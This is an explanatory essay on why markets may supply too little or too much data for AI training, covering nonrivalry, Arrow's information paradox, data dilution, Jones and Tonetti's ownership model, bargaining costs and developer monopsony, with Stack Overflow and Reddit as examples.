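# Paying for Data: Data Markets and the Under-Supply of Data for AI

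## What does it mean to say that too little data is supplied?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers, the firms, laboratories and research groups that train AI models, use data such as text, photographs, recordings, medical images, and logs of how people drive or shop. Much of this data comes from people and organisations that do not build AI. A data producer is any person or organisation whose work or activity creates data, such as a photographer, a forum user or a hospital. An aggregator often stands between producers and developers. It is a firm that collects many producers' data and licenses it as a single collection, as Reddit and stock-photo libraries do.

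Many economists argue that this arrangement yields less data than society should want, because those who bear the cost of creating or releasing data capture little of its value to others. Other economists have modelled markets for personal data and found that these markets can supply too much. Both groups mostly agree on what "too much" and "too little" mean, and they use the terms more narrowly than people do in everyday speech.

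### From producer to user

On the website Stack Overflow, programmers answer other programmers' questions unpaid. Someone works out why a program crashes, spends twenty minutes writing up the fix, and posts it. Stack Overflow, the aggregator, earns money from the collected posts. It licenses the data to AI companies, and Sherwood News reports that 25,000 companies use Stack Internal, a product that applies generative AI to the site's questions and answers. An AI developer trains a model on the archive. Months later, another programmer hits the same crash, asks a chatbot, and gets the fix.

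The user can pay the developer, the developer can pay the aggregator, and the aggregator can pay the person who wrote the answer, but the money often doesn't reach the writer. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Reddit, which receives $60 million a year from Google and has passed none of its licensing income to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Stack Overflow authors get credit instead, because the site requires AI products that draw on its public data to name the posts that most influenced a summary. The developer may also bypass the aggregator and copy the pages from the open web.

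When a hospital photographs a suspicious mole and a pathologist examines the tissue, software can use the picture and the result to learn to recognise skin cancer. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) compares two worlds. In one, each hospital trains software on its own patients. In the other, competing developers can all train on images from every patient in the country, and the resulting software would help doctors everywhere. The hospital doesn't need to be paid to create the data, because it takes the picture to treat the patient. But it may have no reason to share the picture, since the law may forbid sharing and rivals may gain from it. If the hospital did sell the picture, the developer would pay the hospital, which could in principle pass the money on to the patient.

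Developers use data in two ways. In training, the developer runs the data through a model to set its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. In retrieval, the system looks up a document when a user asks a question and uses it to answer. The Stack describes Google's deal to train on Reddit posts and a retrieval deal under which OpenAI's ChatGPT shows attributed quotations from the *Financial Times* with links to the articles.

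### How data differs from oil, labour and ideas

A good is nonrival when any number of people can use it at once without using it up. A radio broadcast is nonrival because an extra listener takes nothing from the others, whereas rice is rival because eating some leaves less for everyone else. A good is excludable when its holder can withhold it from people who do not pay or have no permission. A cinema can turn people away at the door, but the organiser of a firework display cannot stop the neighbours from watching. The two properties are independent, so a good can be both nonrival and excludable, as scrambled television is.

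Appropriability is the share of a good's value that its producer can capture as income. A beekeeper sells the honey but collects nothing for the apples that her bees helped to grow in the orchard next door, so her appropriability is well below one. Producers of information can capture a much smaller share. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, imagined a researcher who discovers that a certain metal withstands high heat. To capture the full value of the finding, the researcher would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, and also any rival who is prompted by the finding to test chemically related metals. Arrow thought patent laws would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" to allow this on a large scale. Without legal protection, the researcher would capture even less, because any single buyer could copy the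 information at almost no cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, apply the same reasoning to datasets, arguing that whoever sells a copy creates a competitor for the next sale.

The slogan that data is the new oil is misleading on the main point, because many people can use the same data at once, while a barrel of oil can be burned only once. Labour is rival in the same way as oil. Jones and Tonetti observe in *Consumers should own their data* that hospitals cannot all employ the world's best radiologist at the same time, though they could all use the best scans.

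Ideas are more similar to data, since they are also nonrival. Jones and Tonetti separate the two by function. An idea is a set of instructions for making something, and data is the remaining information, which serves as an input. For example, the program that steers a self-driving car is an idea, and engineers produce it from data such as sensor readings and the recorded actions of expert drivers. Ideas and data can also differ in how easily their owners can keep others from using them. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, while a company can keep a large body of driving data encrypted on its servers. Data can therefore be more excludable than ideas, though this depends heavily on the data. A car maker can easily lock up its logs, but anyone can read an answer on a public forum. Stack Overflow's contributors also publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others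 reuse the posts if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms.

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) adds that data is nonrival only in principle. Datasets age, attackers can poison them, and questions from a benchmark (a standard test for models) can leak into training data, which makes the test much less informative. Leakage is an example of rivalry, because one party's use spoils the benchmark for others. Ageing seems to me a weaker example, since an old dataset loses value whether or not anyone has used it.

 

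### Data never produced and data never shared

The stock of data is what already exists, and the flow is what people add in each period. Stack Overflow still has a large stock, but its flow has fallen sharply. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports that the archive holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Programmers added about 207,000 questions in March 2014, the busiest month, and about 1,400 in July 2026. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 969 questions for September 2026. The decline was steepest after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but it had begun earlier. Yearly questions fell from 2.2 million in 2016 to 1.3 million in 2022, and many users had long complained of hostile moderation.

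Developers can still train on Stack Overflow's sixty million existing posts, but an archive that hardly grows will have little to offer on software released next year. In a reply carried by Slashdot (2026), a Stack Overflow executive objected that people who predict the company's demise confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge. This is right about the stock of existing posts, but it does not answer the worry about the flow of new ones.

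A data shortage can mean that data is never created, as when a programmer no longer writes an explanation they would once have posted, or that data exists but is not shared, as with skin images kept on a hospital's servers. Trask and Strahm mean the second kind when they call the shortage an "access problem rather than a scarcity problem". They estimate that the world has digitised about 180 zettabytes, roughly a billion times the 180 terabytes of the largest training set they list. The comparison shows that a great deal of data lies outside training sets, but it is a poor measure of what developers are missing, because the size of a dataset does not show whether it would improve a model. An hour of security-camera footage can take up more disk space than thousands of pathology reports.

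The distinction matters because payment affects the two shortfalls differently. Paying for an archive can persuade its owner to open it, but cannot add to what people wrote in 2014. Payment increases the flow of new data only if producers expect to be paid for future work. Much data is also a by-product of other activities. Jones and Tonetti contrast Tesla, which gathers data while customers drive their cars, with Waymo, which generated data by building artificial towns and driving test cars around them. A higher price for driving data might lead a firm to build another test town. It is unlikely to make Tesla's customers drive more, though it might change what Tesla does with the recordings.

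### Too little compared with what?

Economists judge the quantity of data against an efficiency benchmark. A piece of data is worth producing if its total value to all its users exceeds the cost of producing it plus any harm it does, including the loss of privacy. It is worth releasing to one more user if that user's gain exceeds the cost of sending a copy plus the additional harm. The value to every user counts because data is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of a dataset, unlike eating a loaf of bread, leaves no less of it for others.

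Let *V* be the total value of some data, *c* the producer's cost, *h* the harm to other people, and *a* the producer's appropriability, meaning the share of *V* the producer captures. A producer who cares only about income will produce the data when *aV* > *c*, but society gains when *V* > *c* + *h*. Too little data is therefore produced when *aV* < *c* although *V* > *c* + *h*. The opposite error occurs when *aV* > *c* although *V* < *c* + *h*, and the producer profits from data that leaves society worse off.

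Low appropriability alone therefore does not establish a shortfall. A forum user who captures a thousandth of what her answer is worth will still post it if that share outweighs the effort of writing it. Enjoyment and reputation also offset part of that effort. The shortfall is in data that takes too much effort or money for its producer to supply, but is valuable enough that someone should have produced it anyway.

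Nor does the benchmark call for releasing everything. Jones and Tonetti work out the best allocation in a model economy where firms learn from data about their customers and customers dislike having that data used. The ideal fraction of one firm's data for other firms to use approaches

√[(1/*κ*) × *η*/(1 − *η*)]

where *η* measures how strongly output responds to data and *κ* is the weight people put on keeping their data from those other firms. If *κ* quadruples, the ideal fraction halves. The authors suggest a value of *η* between 0.03 and 0.10. Some of the data that sits unshared on company servers belongs there, on this account, and the task is to find the part that does not.

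A low price can accompany either too much data or too little, depending on how the data arises, so price alone is a poor guide to whether data is under-supplied. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, model people whose data reveal things about one another. If a friend's location history already shows where I spent the evening, I have less reason to guard my own and will sell it for very little. Prices fall and people share more than is good for them collectively, so closing the market can sometimes make society better off. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, point out that this model treats data as something people already have. When they study creative works, which take effort to produce, they find that a powerful buyer pays low prices and gets too little good work.

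A seller's complaint about not being paid also doesn't prove that too little data is supplied. Suppose a photographer learns that a developer trained a model on her pictures without paying. If she would have taken the same pictures anyway, and continues to take them, the quantity of data has not changed. She may well have a strong claim in fairness to part of the proceeds, but that claim is about how to divide income. Jia and colleagues argue that excluding producers from the proceeds will shrink the supply of good and varied data. Supporting that prediction requires evidence about how producers behave, not just about who received the money.

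Even the fall in questions on Stack Overflow is ambiguous by this test. If most of the missing questions were repeats that a chatbot can now answer in seconds, programmers have saved time and little has been lost. The loss comes when a programmer solves a new problem in a private chat and never posts the answer, which would have helped thousands of later readers and helped train the models they use. The programmer has no reason to count those people's benefit when deciding whether to post it.

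### Payment and access

Suppose a dataset is worth producing, but its producer will not do the work unpaid. The producer could charge for the data, as a carpenter charges for a chair. If the chair sells for what it costs to make, the price excludes only people who value it at less than the wood and labour that went into it. But once a dataset exists, another copy costs almost nothing, so any price above zero excludes some users who would have gained from the data at no cost to anyone, perhaps a university laboratory or a small firm with an untested product. If the data is free, nobody is excluded, but the producer earns nothing from users.

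Lawyers and economists call this the trade-off between incentives and access. Dai and colleagues trace it through American copyright and patent law, which grants creators temporary exclusive rights to encourage new work, even though those rights make existing work more expensive. They stress the burden on people who want to build on earlier work, including AI developers. Arrow wrote in 1962 that a market economy supports invention by creating property rights in the result, and that the better those rights work, the more the information is underused.

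Charging for data would exclude nobody if the seller could charge each buyer what the data was worth to them. Individually negotiated licences partly achieve this, at least for buyers large enough to negotiate. Where reuse does harm, as with medical records, the right price is above zero even after the data exists, so Arrow's ideal price of zero fits a published proof or a map better than a patient's file. A charge equal to the harm keeps out only those users who would gain less than the harm they cause.

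The trade-off also differs between existing data and data yet to be produced. Arrow considered it an advantage that owners find it hard to charge for existing information, provided that copying costs nothing, because free distribution then makes the best use of it. By that reasoning, the open licence on Stack Overflow's archive served the public well when developers trained on sixty million posts, but it provides no payment for writing new ones. Arrow's theoretical solution was to separate the producer's reward from any charge to users, which he said would happen in "an ideal socialist economy". Governments attempt a modest version of this when they pay for data and then give it away.

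## Why do owners keep useful data to themselves?

Most owners of datasets don't sell copies to everyone who asks, even though an extra copy costs almost nothing to make and selling it would seem to benefit them. Trask and Strahm point out that even Meta, Apple and Google tend to reserve the data they acquire for their own products. Sometimes the law or a promise of confidentiality prevents an owner from selling, as with many hospital records. But an owner who is free to sell and wants the money may still hold back, and economists have been working out why since the 1960s.

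### Before the sale

Arrow's 1962 paper contains a paradox about selling information. Buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. For example, a racing tipster who names the horse to prove that the tip is good has nothing left to sell. If the tipster withholds the name, the customer has to pay on trust.

Data can make this worse, because inspecting a dataset may mean receiving a perfect copy. If a hospital lets a developer try out a million labelled skin images, the developer has the whole file, whereas an engineer who glimpses a rival's design in a meeting keeps only what she remembers. A contract can require the developer to delete the images, but the hospital would then have to find out whether the developer did so and whether it trained anything on them first.

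In another respect, data is easier to sell than a racing tip, because the owner can show part of it. The hospital can hand over a thousand images and tell the developer how many patients the full set covers, which cameras were used, and how many diagnoses were confirmed under the microscope. The developer can check from the sample that the pictures are sharp and the labels correct. Judging how much the other 999,000 images would improve its software is much harder, since that depends on what data the developer already has. Images that would greatly improve a small laboratory's program might add nothing to the program of a firm with a similar collection. The surest test is to train on the whole set, but that is what the hospital is selling. A cautious buyer therefore offers a lower price to allow for the risk that the data will help less than hoped, and the owners of the best collections have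 the most reason to refuse it.

Copyright reduces the paradox for some producers. A photographer can display her pictures on a website and keep the right to charge for their use. Copyright helps the owner of temperature readings or delivery times much less, because it does not generally cover bare facts. Some technical methods let a buyer test data without taking a copy, and these would address the cause of the paradox if they worked cheaply.

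### After the sale

Trask and Strahm argue that each buyer of data becomes a competitor for the next sale. They also describe "economic bundling", in which a copy comes with all its possible uses, including those the seller never thought to price. Suppose a haulage firm sells its vehicle logs to a map maker that wants to measure traffic speeds. The same logs show which warehouses are busy, which an investor would pay to know, and someone could use them to train a model to predict delivery times. The firm has charged for one use but handed over all of them. A licence can limit the map maker to maps, but the firm would struggle to prove a breach by inspecting somebody else's trained model.

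Trask and Strahm overgeneralize when they conclude from this that information markets are failed markets. Credit bureaus have long pooled the records of competing lenders, and map companies license their maps to other firms. Jones and Tonetti mention both examples. These sellers surely capture only part of the value, but evidently enough to keep selling.

Buyers, for their part, worry that the seller will sell the same data again. *Data sales and data dilution*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, models a firm that is the only source of some data and cannot bind itself to stop selling it. The model assumes that the data loses value to each buyer as more buyers hold it. Suppose that daily counts of cars outside supermarkets are worth $100,000 to one investment fund if no other fund has them, $40,000 to each of two funds, and $10,000 to each of three. The seller would earn the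 most by selling to only one fund. But once that fund has paid, the seller can make more money by selling to a second and a third. The first fund expects this, so it offers only $10,000. The seller then earns $30,000 from three sales, and if the counts cost $50,000 to compile, it never compiles them.

In this model, a data monopolist cannot charge enough, so it may collect too little data or let the quality slip, whereas people who worry about data monopolies usually fear that they will charge too much. Subscriptions partly solve this problem. If the funds pay every month, a vendor with two subscribers at $40,000 who signs up a third for $10,000 loses $30,000 a month from each of the first two, so it has a reason to stop at two. *Data sales and data dilution* predicts that sellers will use subscriptions when they are not short of cash, the possible audience is broad and the data keeps its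 value for a long time, and the authors find support for this in online data markets. They estimate that consumers also do better under subscriptions, even though sellers earn more, because the extra profit pays for better data. They warn that a regulator who removes that profit could end up with worse data.

Subscriptions suit retrieval better than training, because a developer that stops paying loses access to the documents its system looked up but keeps any model it has already trained on them.

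Resale and dilution only partly explain hoarding, though. An owner whose data already sits on a server, and who has nothing else at stake, should prefer selling it at a low price to not selling it. Both problems discourage the collection of new data more than the sale of existing data. An owner who refuses a sale that costs nothing to fulfil must expect either a better offer later or some damage to the rest of its business from selling.

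### Helping a rival

Jones and Tonetti built their model around that damage. Each firm in it makes one product, say a self-driving car, and produces an output of

Y = D^η × L

where L is the firm's labour, D is the data it can use, and η, as in the formula for ideal sharing, measures how strongly output responds to data. Data arises as a by-product, so every mile that customers drive adds to the log. With η = 0.06, ten times the data multiplies output by 10^0.06, or about 1.15, and the same workers produce 15% more. A hundred times the data yields about 32% more. Higher output also generates more data, which raises output again, and this feedback lifts the gain from a tenfold increase to nearly 16%.

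The value of 0.06 for η comes from a guess about the size of the data economy. In the model, spending on data as a share of national income equals η/(1 − η) × (σ − 1)/σ, where σ measures how readily customers switch between products. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 4 and guess that data accounts for no more than about 5% of income, which gives an η of roughly 0.06. They also look at image-recognition software, where each doubling of the training images cut the error rate by between 5% and 6% on average. This evidence supports the shape of the curve, but estimating η from it requires a further assumption about how much a lower error rate is worth.

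A car maker that sells its logs still has them, but it holds back because a competitor could learn from the logs and take its place, which economists call creative destruction. In the numerical example, a firm that sells all its data faces a 20% risk each year of losing its market, which gives it an expected life of five years. The risk grows with the square of the share sold, so selling a small share is fairly safe, but the risk rises faster as the firm sells more.

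The firm sells up to the point where a little more income from data just offsets a little more danger. Jones and Tonetti write this condition as

p × Y × (1 − 1/ε) = δ₀ × s × V

The left side is the income from selling slightly more data. Here p is the data's price, Y is the amount the firm generates, and the term in brackets allows for the fall in price as the firm sells more. The right side is the expected loss, where s is the share already sold, V is the firm's value, and δ₀ sets how dangerous selling is. For a firm worth $10 billion, using the paper's value for δ₀ of 0.4, raising the share sold from 13% to 14% costs shareholders about $5 million a year in added risk, while raising it from 50% to 51% costs them about $20 million.

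In this model, displacement hurts a firm's shareholders but not society, because the product survives under a new owner. Firms share too little data because they count displacement as a loss, while a planner who wanted the best for everyone would ignore it. Real business failures do harm society, for example when workers scatter and their skills are lost, so the gap between private and social losses is probably narrower than in the model.

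### What changes with the owner

Jones and Tonetti compare the planner's choice with three other arrangements. In the first, firms own the data about their customers. In the second, consumers own it and sell it, through an intermediary, to as many firms as they like. In the third, firms own the data but the government forbids them to sell it, to protect privacy. The figures below come from their 2019 working paper and measure welfare in terms of consumption. A figure of 92.5% means that people are as well off as they would be under the planner's choice if they consumed 7.5% less.

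| Who decides | Share of data that other firms use | Share of its own customers' data that a firm uses | Yearly risk of displacement | Welfare, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 56% | 56% | 6.4% | 100% |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 49% | 4.8% | 99.5% |
| Firms own data | 13% | 100% | 0.3% | 92.5% |
| Government bans sales | 0% | 100% | 0% | 39.6% |

Firms use all the data they have about their own customers, which is too much, because the customers bear the loss of privacy. They also share less than a quarter of what the planner would. Consumers choose nearly what the planner would, because they feel the loss of privacy themselves and don't care which car maker survives. They still sell slightly too little, because firms with some monopoly power value data at less than its full worth to society and so offer a low price for it.

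In their published 2020 article, Jones and Tonetti again conclude that consumer ownership of data can come close to the optimum. According to a summary by its publisher, the American Economic Association (2020), firms sell competitors just 25% of the data that consumers would sell. The working paper's figures of 13% and 49% give almost the same ratio.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not measure any real economy, as Jones and Tonetti say. They chose their own values for the risk of displacement and the weight on privacy because nobody has good estimates of either. They deliberately set the privacy weight high, treating the exposure of all one's data to all firms as equivalent to a 10% cut in consumption, even though they cite an experiment in which most of the MIT students surveyed would give away three friends' email addresses for a pizza. Their 2018 draft, with η at 0.08 and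 some other settings different, produced different numbers but the same ranking. In that draft, the planner shared 66% of data, consumers 59% and firms 16%, while welfare was 98.9% under consumer ownership, 89.2% under firm ownership and 34.3% under a ban.

The ranking of the two kinds of ownership is fairly robust within the model. Jones and Tonetti varied the danger of displacement and the weight on privacy across a wide range. With η at 0.06, welfare was about 5% higher on average under consumer ownership than under firm ownership, and at worst 0.2% lower. Firm ownership did better only when the threat of displacement was weak and people cared a great deal about privacy. If the threat is weaker still, firms sell more data than the planner wants. Firms therefore hoard data because it could help someone take their customers, not simply because they own it.

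The large loss predicted under a ban needs more caution, because most of it comes from the assumption that every firm can learn from every other. The working paper's settings give an economy of about 84,000 firms. A ban leaves each firm with only its own data, roughly a ten-thousandth of what it could use when firms sell 13% of their data. Even with η as low as 0.06, that cuts consumption by about 45%. If only a hundred firms had data useful to one another, and everything else stayed the same, the formula would give a loss of about 15%.

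### Why the parties don't strike a deal

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain freely and at no cost, a resource ends up in its most valuable use whoever owns it first. So if Waymo would gain $50 million from Tesla's driving data and Tesla would lose $30 million by parting with it, they should agree on a price in between.

One obstacle to sharing data is that the people who would gain most may have no part in the negotiation. Suppose that if Tesla shared its data with Waymo, Waymo would gain $20 million, Tesla would lose $30 million, and riders in driverless cars would gain $40 million from better and cheaper rides. Society would be $30 million better off, but no price would suit both companies, because Waymo would pay at most $20 million and Tesla would need at least $30 million. *Pareto-Improving Data-Sharing* (2022) derives a result of this kind from a classic model of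 two firms, such as cafés, at opposite ends of a street with customers spread between them. The data records where each customer lives. If the cafés share all of it, they compete harder. Customers gain and the market works more efficiently, but both cafés earn less, so neither will agree to share.

*Selling Data to a Competitor* (2023) uses the same street but finds that both firms can profit from a sale that covers only some customers. Such a sale can leave customers worse off or benefit everyone, depending on the deal. A firm that refuses to share its whole database may therefore be willing to sell a well-chosen part of it. However, the data in these models helps firms set prices. Jones and Tonetti leave pricing out and study data that improves the product, and AI training data is mostly of that kind.

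A second obstacle is that neither side can make a believable promise. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms cannot commit to leaving data unused or unsold, and that consumers cannot commit to selling theirs to a single firm. Much of their result depends on the assumption about consumers. If drivers could sign an exclusive contract, Tesla would offer them a cheaper car for promising never to sell their data to Waymo. Many would accept, and Tesla would again keep the data from other firms, even though the drivers owned it. In the working paper, Jones and Tonetti suggest that a law against exclusive contracts could prevent such deals, or that consumers might be unable to keep such a promise.

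That complicates consumer ownership as a remedy. Jones and Tonetti describe Gmail users and Tesla drivers as paying partly with exclusive rights to their data. If companies can write exclusivity into their terms of service today, they could presumably still do so once consumers owned the data, unless the law stopped them. Much of the gain in the model therefore comes from forbidding exclusive deals, and a legislature that transferred ownership without forbidding them might achieve little.

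Selling also takes effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that consumer ownership delivers the gain only if people can license their data cheaply and widely. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act gives people control over their personal data through consent. The paper interprets India's Account Aggregator framework as an attempt to lower the cost of licensing. The framework lets people authorise one financial institution to pass their records to another. Jones and Tonetti warn that a law that lets consumers opt out of sales but gives them no way to be paid for agreeing could come close to a ban, because people who value their privacy would have no income to weigh against it.

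### Whose data is useful to whom

In the model, one firm's data is as useful as any other's. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University, objects that real data is often specific to the firm that gathered it. It cites interviews by Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg of New York University, who asked people from junior engineers to senior executives how they would use data exported from Facebook to build a competitor. The data turned out to be too limited to recreate Facebook and too specific to it to be much use for anything else. The centre also cites the casino company Caesars. When part of the company went bankrupt, assessors valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, more than any other asset. But according to an official report, the programme was likely to be hard to sell because another company would struggle to merge it into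 its own.

The model's equations still work if firms cannot learn from one another, although the Center for Growth and Opportunity claims that they break down. The equations then describe firms that learn only from their own customers, much as under the ban, and ownership of data matters far less. But the Center has a good point that the model's conclusions depend on firms learning from one another. Jones and Tonetti partly concede this when they suggest that the model fits a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, better than a whole economy. They also cite work by Patrick Bajari and colleagues, who found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved as it gathered more weeks of data on that product, but that adding more products to a category barely improved the forecasts for that category.

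How useful data is outside the company that collected it depends on what the AI developer is building. A developer can train a language model on Facebook posts without rebuilding Facebook, and a model that learns from miscellaneous text can use writing from almost anywhere. Factory sensor readings are harder to use. A developer may need to know which machine produced them, how the engineers set it up and what the column headings mean, and the factory's staff may be the only people who can explain. In such cases, the owner may still have the data because nobody outside would pay much for it, rather than because the owner is hoarding it.

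### When exclusivity is what the buyer pays for

The supermarket car counts suggest that data may not be nonrival in the way that matters. When a second fund reads the file, the first fund still has its copy but makes less profit from it, so in that sense the data behaves like a rival good.

However, the first fund's loss is not an equal loss to society. Part of its profit came from trading with people who did not have the counts, so when the data spreads, some of that money moves to others. Share prices may also reflect the supermarkets' real sales sooner, which helps investors generally. There is even less conflict with skin images, because a hospital's software detects a melanoma just as well when a hundred other hospitals have trained on the same pictures. The hospital might lose some patients who used to come for its superior diagnosis, but patients elsewhere would get a better one.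 Dilution therefore explains why owners are reluctant to share, but does not show that sharing would be wasteful.

One reason for governments not to simply force owners to open their databases is that exclusive profit sometimes pays for collecting the data. The vendor who counts cars would stop counting if every fund could demand a free copy. The model by Jones and Tonetti cannot show this effect, because firms in it get their data as a by-product whatever the rules. In slides from 2020, though, Jones and Tonetti list a weaker incentive to collect data among the drawbacks of forced sharing. They ask whether a narrower duty might do better, with aircraft safety data after a crash as their example. An airline gathers that information for its own purposes anyway, and withholding it could lead to deaths on other airlines.

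What goes wrong therefore depends largely on the type of owner. A specialist vendor whose customers are not its competitors is eager to sell, perhaps too eager, but may not earn enough to keep collecting data. A car maker or a search engine collects plenty of data without being paid for it, but has a business to protect. Such a company may prefer to sell the whole business rather than just the data. Jones and Tonetti observe that nonrivalry encourages firms to merge, because merged firms can pool their data. For example, two hospital networks that would never sell each other their scans could train on all of them after a merger.

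Withholding data benefits its owner only if the owner can keep others from using it. Stack Overflow would have gained little protection by refusing deals with AI companies whose chatbots compete with it, because anyone could already read and reuse its posts. The deals were therefore less reckless than they look under the model.

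## Would stronger ownership rights produce the right amount of data?

Coase's argument that free bargaining puts a resource to its best use appeals to supporters of stronger copyright. If a photographer had a clear legal right to stop developers from training on her pictures, a developer that wanted them would have to make her an offer. The payment would also give her a reason to take more pictures.

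American creators do not have clear rights over the use of their work in AI training. The US doctrine of fair use permits some uses of copyrighted works without permission or payment, and courts decide case by case whether training qualifies. Dai and colleagues compare two rulings from 2025. One court held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not on books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Another court excused Meta for training on pirated books, but stressed that better evidence from the authors might have changed the outcome. An author and a developer who expect different rulings may disagree about whether the author has anything to sell.

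### The cost of bargaining

The usual reply to Coase is that bargaining is expensive. Suppose a Stack Overflow answer adds ten cents to the value of a model, but finding the author, agreeing on terms and sending the money costs two dollars. Under strict rights, the developer leaves the answer out even if the author would have accepted a cent for it, whereas under free use the developer trains on it. These transaction costs mostly keep developers from using data that already exists.

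Split ownership makes deals harder to reach. Suppose a developer would pay $1,000 for a documentary whose footage, script, narration and music belong to four people. Each would accept $100, but each knows the deal needs her consent and holds out for $400. The developer refuses, although everyone could have gained. The legal scholar Michael Heller called this problem "the tragedy of the anticommons" in 1998. It is less serious for a whole training set, because a developer that fails to get one documentary can usually train on another.

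Aggregators also lower transaction costs. One contract with Reddit covers an enormous number of posts, because users grant the site training rights as a condition of taking part. If transaction costs were the only obstacle, strong rights and a few efficient aggregators might come close to Coase's result. But in Dai and colleagues' model, creators produce too little data even when there are no transaction costs.

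### One developer sets the price

The model has one developer and many creators. Each creator decides how much effort to put into a work, and each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. Effort here means quality that the developer can check and pay for, such as whether a program passes its tests. Because the developer is the only buyer, the market is a monopsony, and the developer can hold the price down by buying less.

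In a simple model, a single creator makes a work that does not build on anyone else's. If she puts in effort *e*, the work is worth *e* to the developer and costs her *e*²/2 to make. At the margin, an extra unit of effort adds 1 to the work's value and *e* to her cost, so the efficient effort is 1. The work is then worth 1 and costs 0.5, leaving a surplus of 0.5.

If the developer instead sets a price *p* for each unit of effort, the creator earns *pe* − *e*²/2, which is largest when *e* = *p*. The developer therefore has to pay *e* per unit, or *e*² in total, to obtain an effort of *e*. Its profit is *e* − *e*², which peaks at *e* = 0.5.

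| | Effort | Price per unit | Developer's gain | Creator's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient effort | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Developer sets the price | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

A quarter of the possible surplus is lost. When effort is 0.5, a little more would be worth twice what it costs the creator, but the developer doesn't buy it because it would have to pay the higher price for all the effort it already buys. A law that fixed the price at 1 would not help much either, because the developer would make no profit and any fixed cost would drive it out of the market.

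Free use does worse in this model because creators make no effort when the price is zero. But the model leaves out other reasons to create, such as selling to readers, building a reputation or enjoying the work. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a developer allowed to copy existing work for free can still sign a contract for new work.

Coase's bargainers would find a way to capture the missing 0.125 of surplus. Dai and colleagues concede that the developer could recover it by paying 1 per unit of effort and charging the creator 0.5 to take part. They consider this unrealistic because sellers would distrust a buyer who asked them for money first, and the developer would have little reason to keep its promise after collecting the fee. But an ordinary commission would work just as well. The developer could offer slightly more than 0.5 for a work that reaches an effort of 1, and nothing for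 a worse one. The creator would accept, and the developer would keep nearly 0.5 instead of 0.25. This requires only that the developer can check quality and knows what the work costs to make, both of which the model already assumes.

The shortfall therefore comes from a powerful buyer paying a flat rate. This is a fair description of a developer that posts one rate for thousands of contributors without knowing their costs, but a poor description of one negotiating with a newspaper group.

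More competition between developers can widen the shortfall, because data is nonrival. If developers were competing for something rival, such as a programmer's working hours, they would bid the price up towards 1. Suppose instead that two developers with separate customers each value the creator's work at *e*, and each sets its own rate. The creator responds to the sum of the two rates, so each developer benefits from effort that the other has paid for. Each offers a third, and effort rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. But the work is now worth twice as much to society, so the efficient effort is 2. The creator supplies a third of the efficient amount, compared with half when there was one buyer.

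Ichihashi, in *Competing Data Intermediaries*, finds a related problem in the trade in personal data. People can sell the same record to several brokers, who must then compete to resell it. The brokers anticipate this, so they offer people little for their data. If the final buyers use the data to extract more money from consumers, competition among brokers can lead to the same outcome as a monopoly.

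### The originality penalty

Creative works also resemble one another. Dai and colleagues treat each work as an imperfect measurement of the best answer to some question. Each work has its own errors, which its creator can reduce by taking more care. Most works also share an error that comes from a common convention or prejudice, such as the plot in which two badly matched lovers end up together. Averaging many works removes the individual errors but leaves the shared one, just as averaging surveyors' measurements of a tower doesn't correct a fault shared by their tapes. In the model, original creators are the ones the shared convention or prejudice influences least.

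The developer's revenue depends on the precision of its combined estimate, which is one divided by the variance. An original creator adds her whole effort *e* to precision. Similar creators add much less. If their total effort is *E* and their shared error has a variance of 1, together they add

*E* / (1 + *E*)

which never reaches 1, however hard they work.

This difference determines how far the developer cuts back. Effort is efficient when the value of a little more work equals its cost to the creator, *e*. The developer stops earlier, when that value equals 2*e*, because total spending is *e*² and rises at that rate. Extra work by the original creator is always worth 1, so her efficient effort is 1 but her actual effort is 0.5, or 50% of the efficient amount.

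For a large number *N* of similar creators, the value of extra work is roughly 1/*E*², or 1/(*N*²*e*²). Setting this equal to *e* gives the efficient effort, *e*³ = 1/*N*². Setting it equal to 2*e* gives the actual effort, *e*³ = 1/(2*N*²). Similar creators therefore keep the cube root of one half, or about 79%, of the efficient amount. As the developer cuts back on their work, what remains becomes scarcer and more valuable, so the developer soon stops cutting. The original creator's work does not gain value in this way, so the developer cuts it further.

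The table applies these formulas to a market with one original creator and a thousand similar ones. A thousand similar creators are not quite enough to reach the 79% limit.

| | One original creator | A thousand similar creators, together |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient effort | 1 | 9.3 |
| Effort in the market | 0.5 | 7.3 |
| Share of efficient effort kept | 50% | 78% |
| Precision added at the efficient effort | 1 | 0.90 |
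| Precision added in the market | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Price per unit of effort | 0.5 | 0.007 |

Nearly all the lost precision comes from the one original creator. Dai and colleagues use the term "originality penalty" for the way her effort falls further than the others' below the level that would be best for everyone. The name is a little misleading, because in this example the developer pays her nearly 70 times as much per unit of effort as it pays the others. But she supplies only half the effort that would be best for everyone. If she is a specialist or a well-regarded publisher with other ways to earn a living, the income from that effort may not be enough to keep her in the market.

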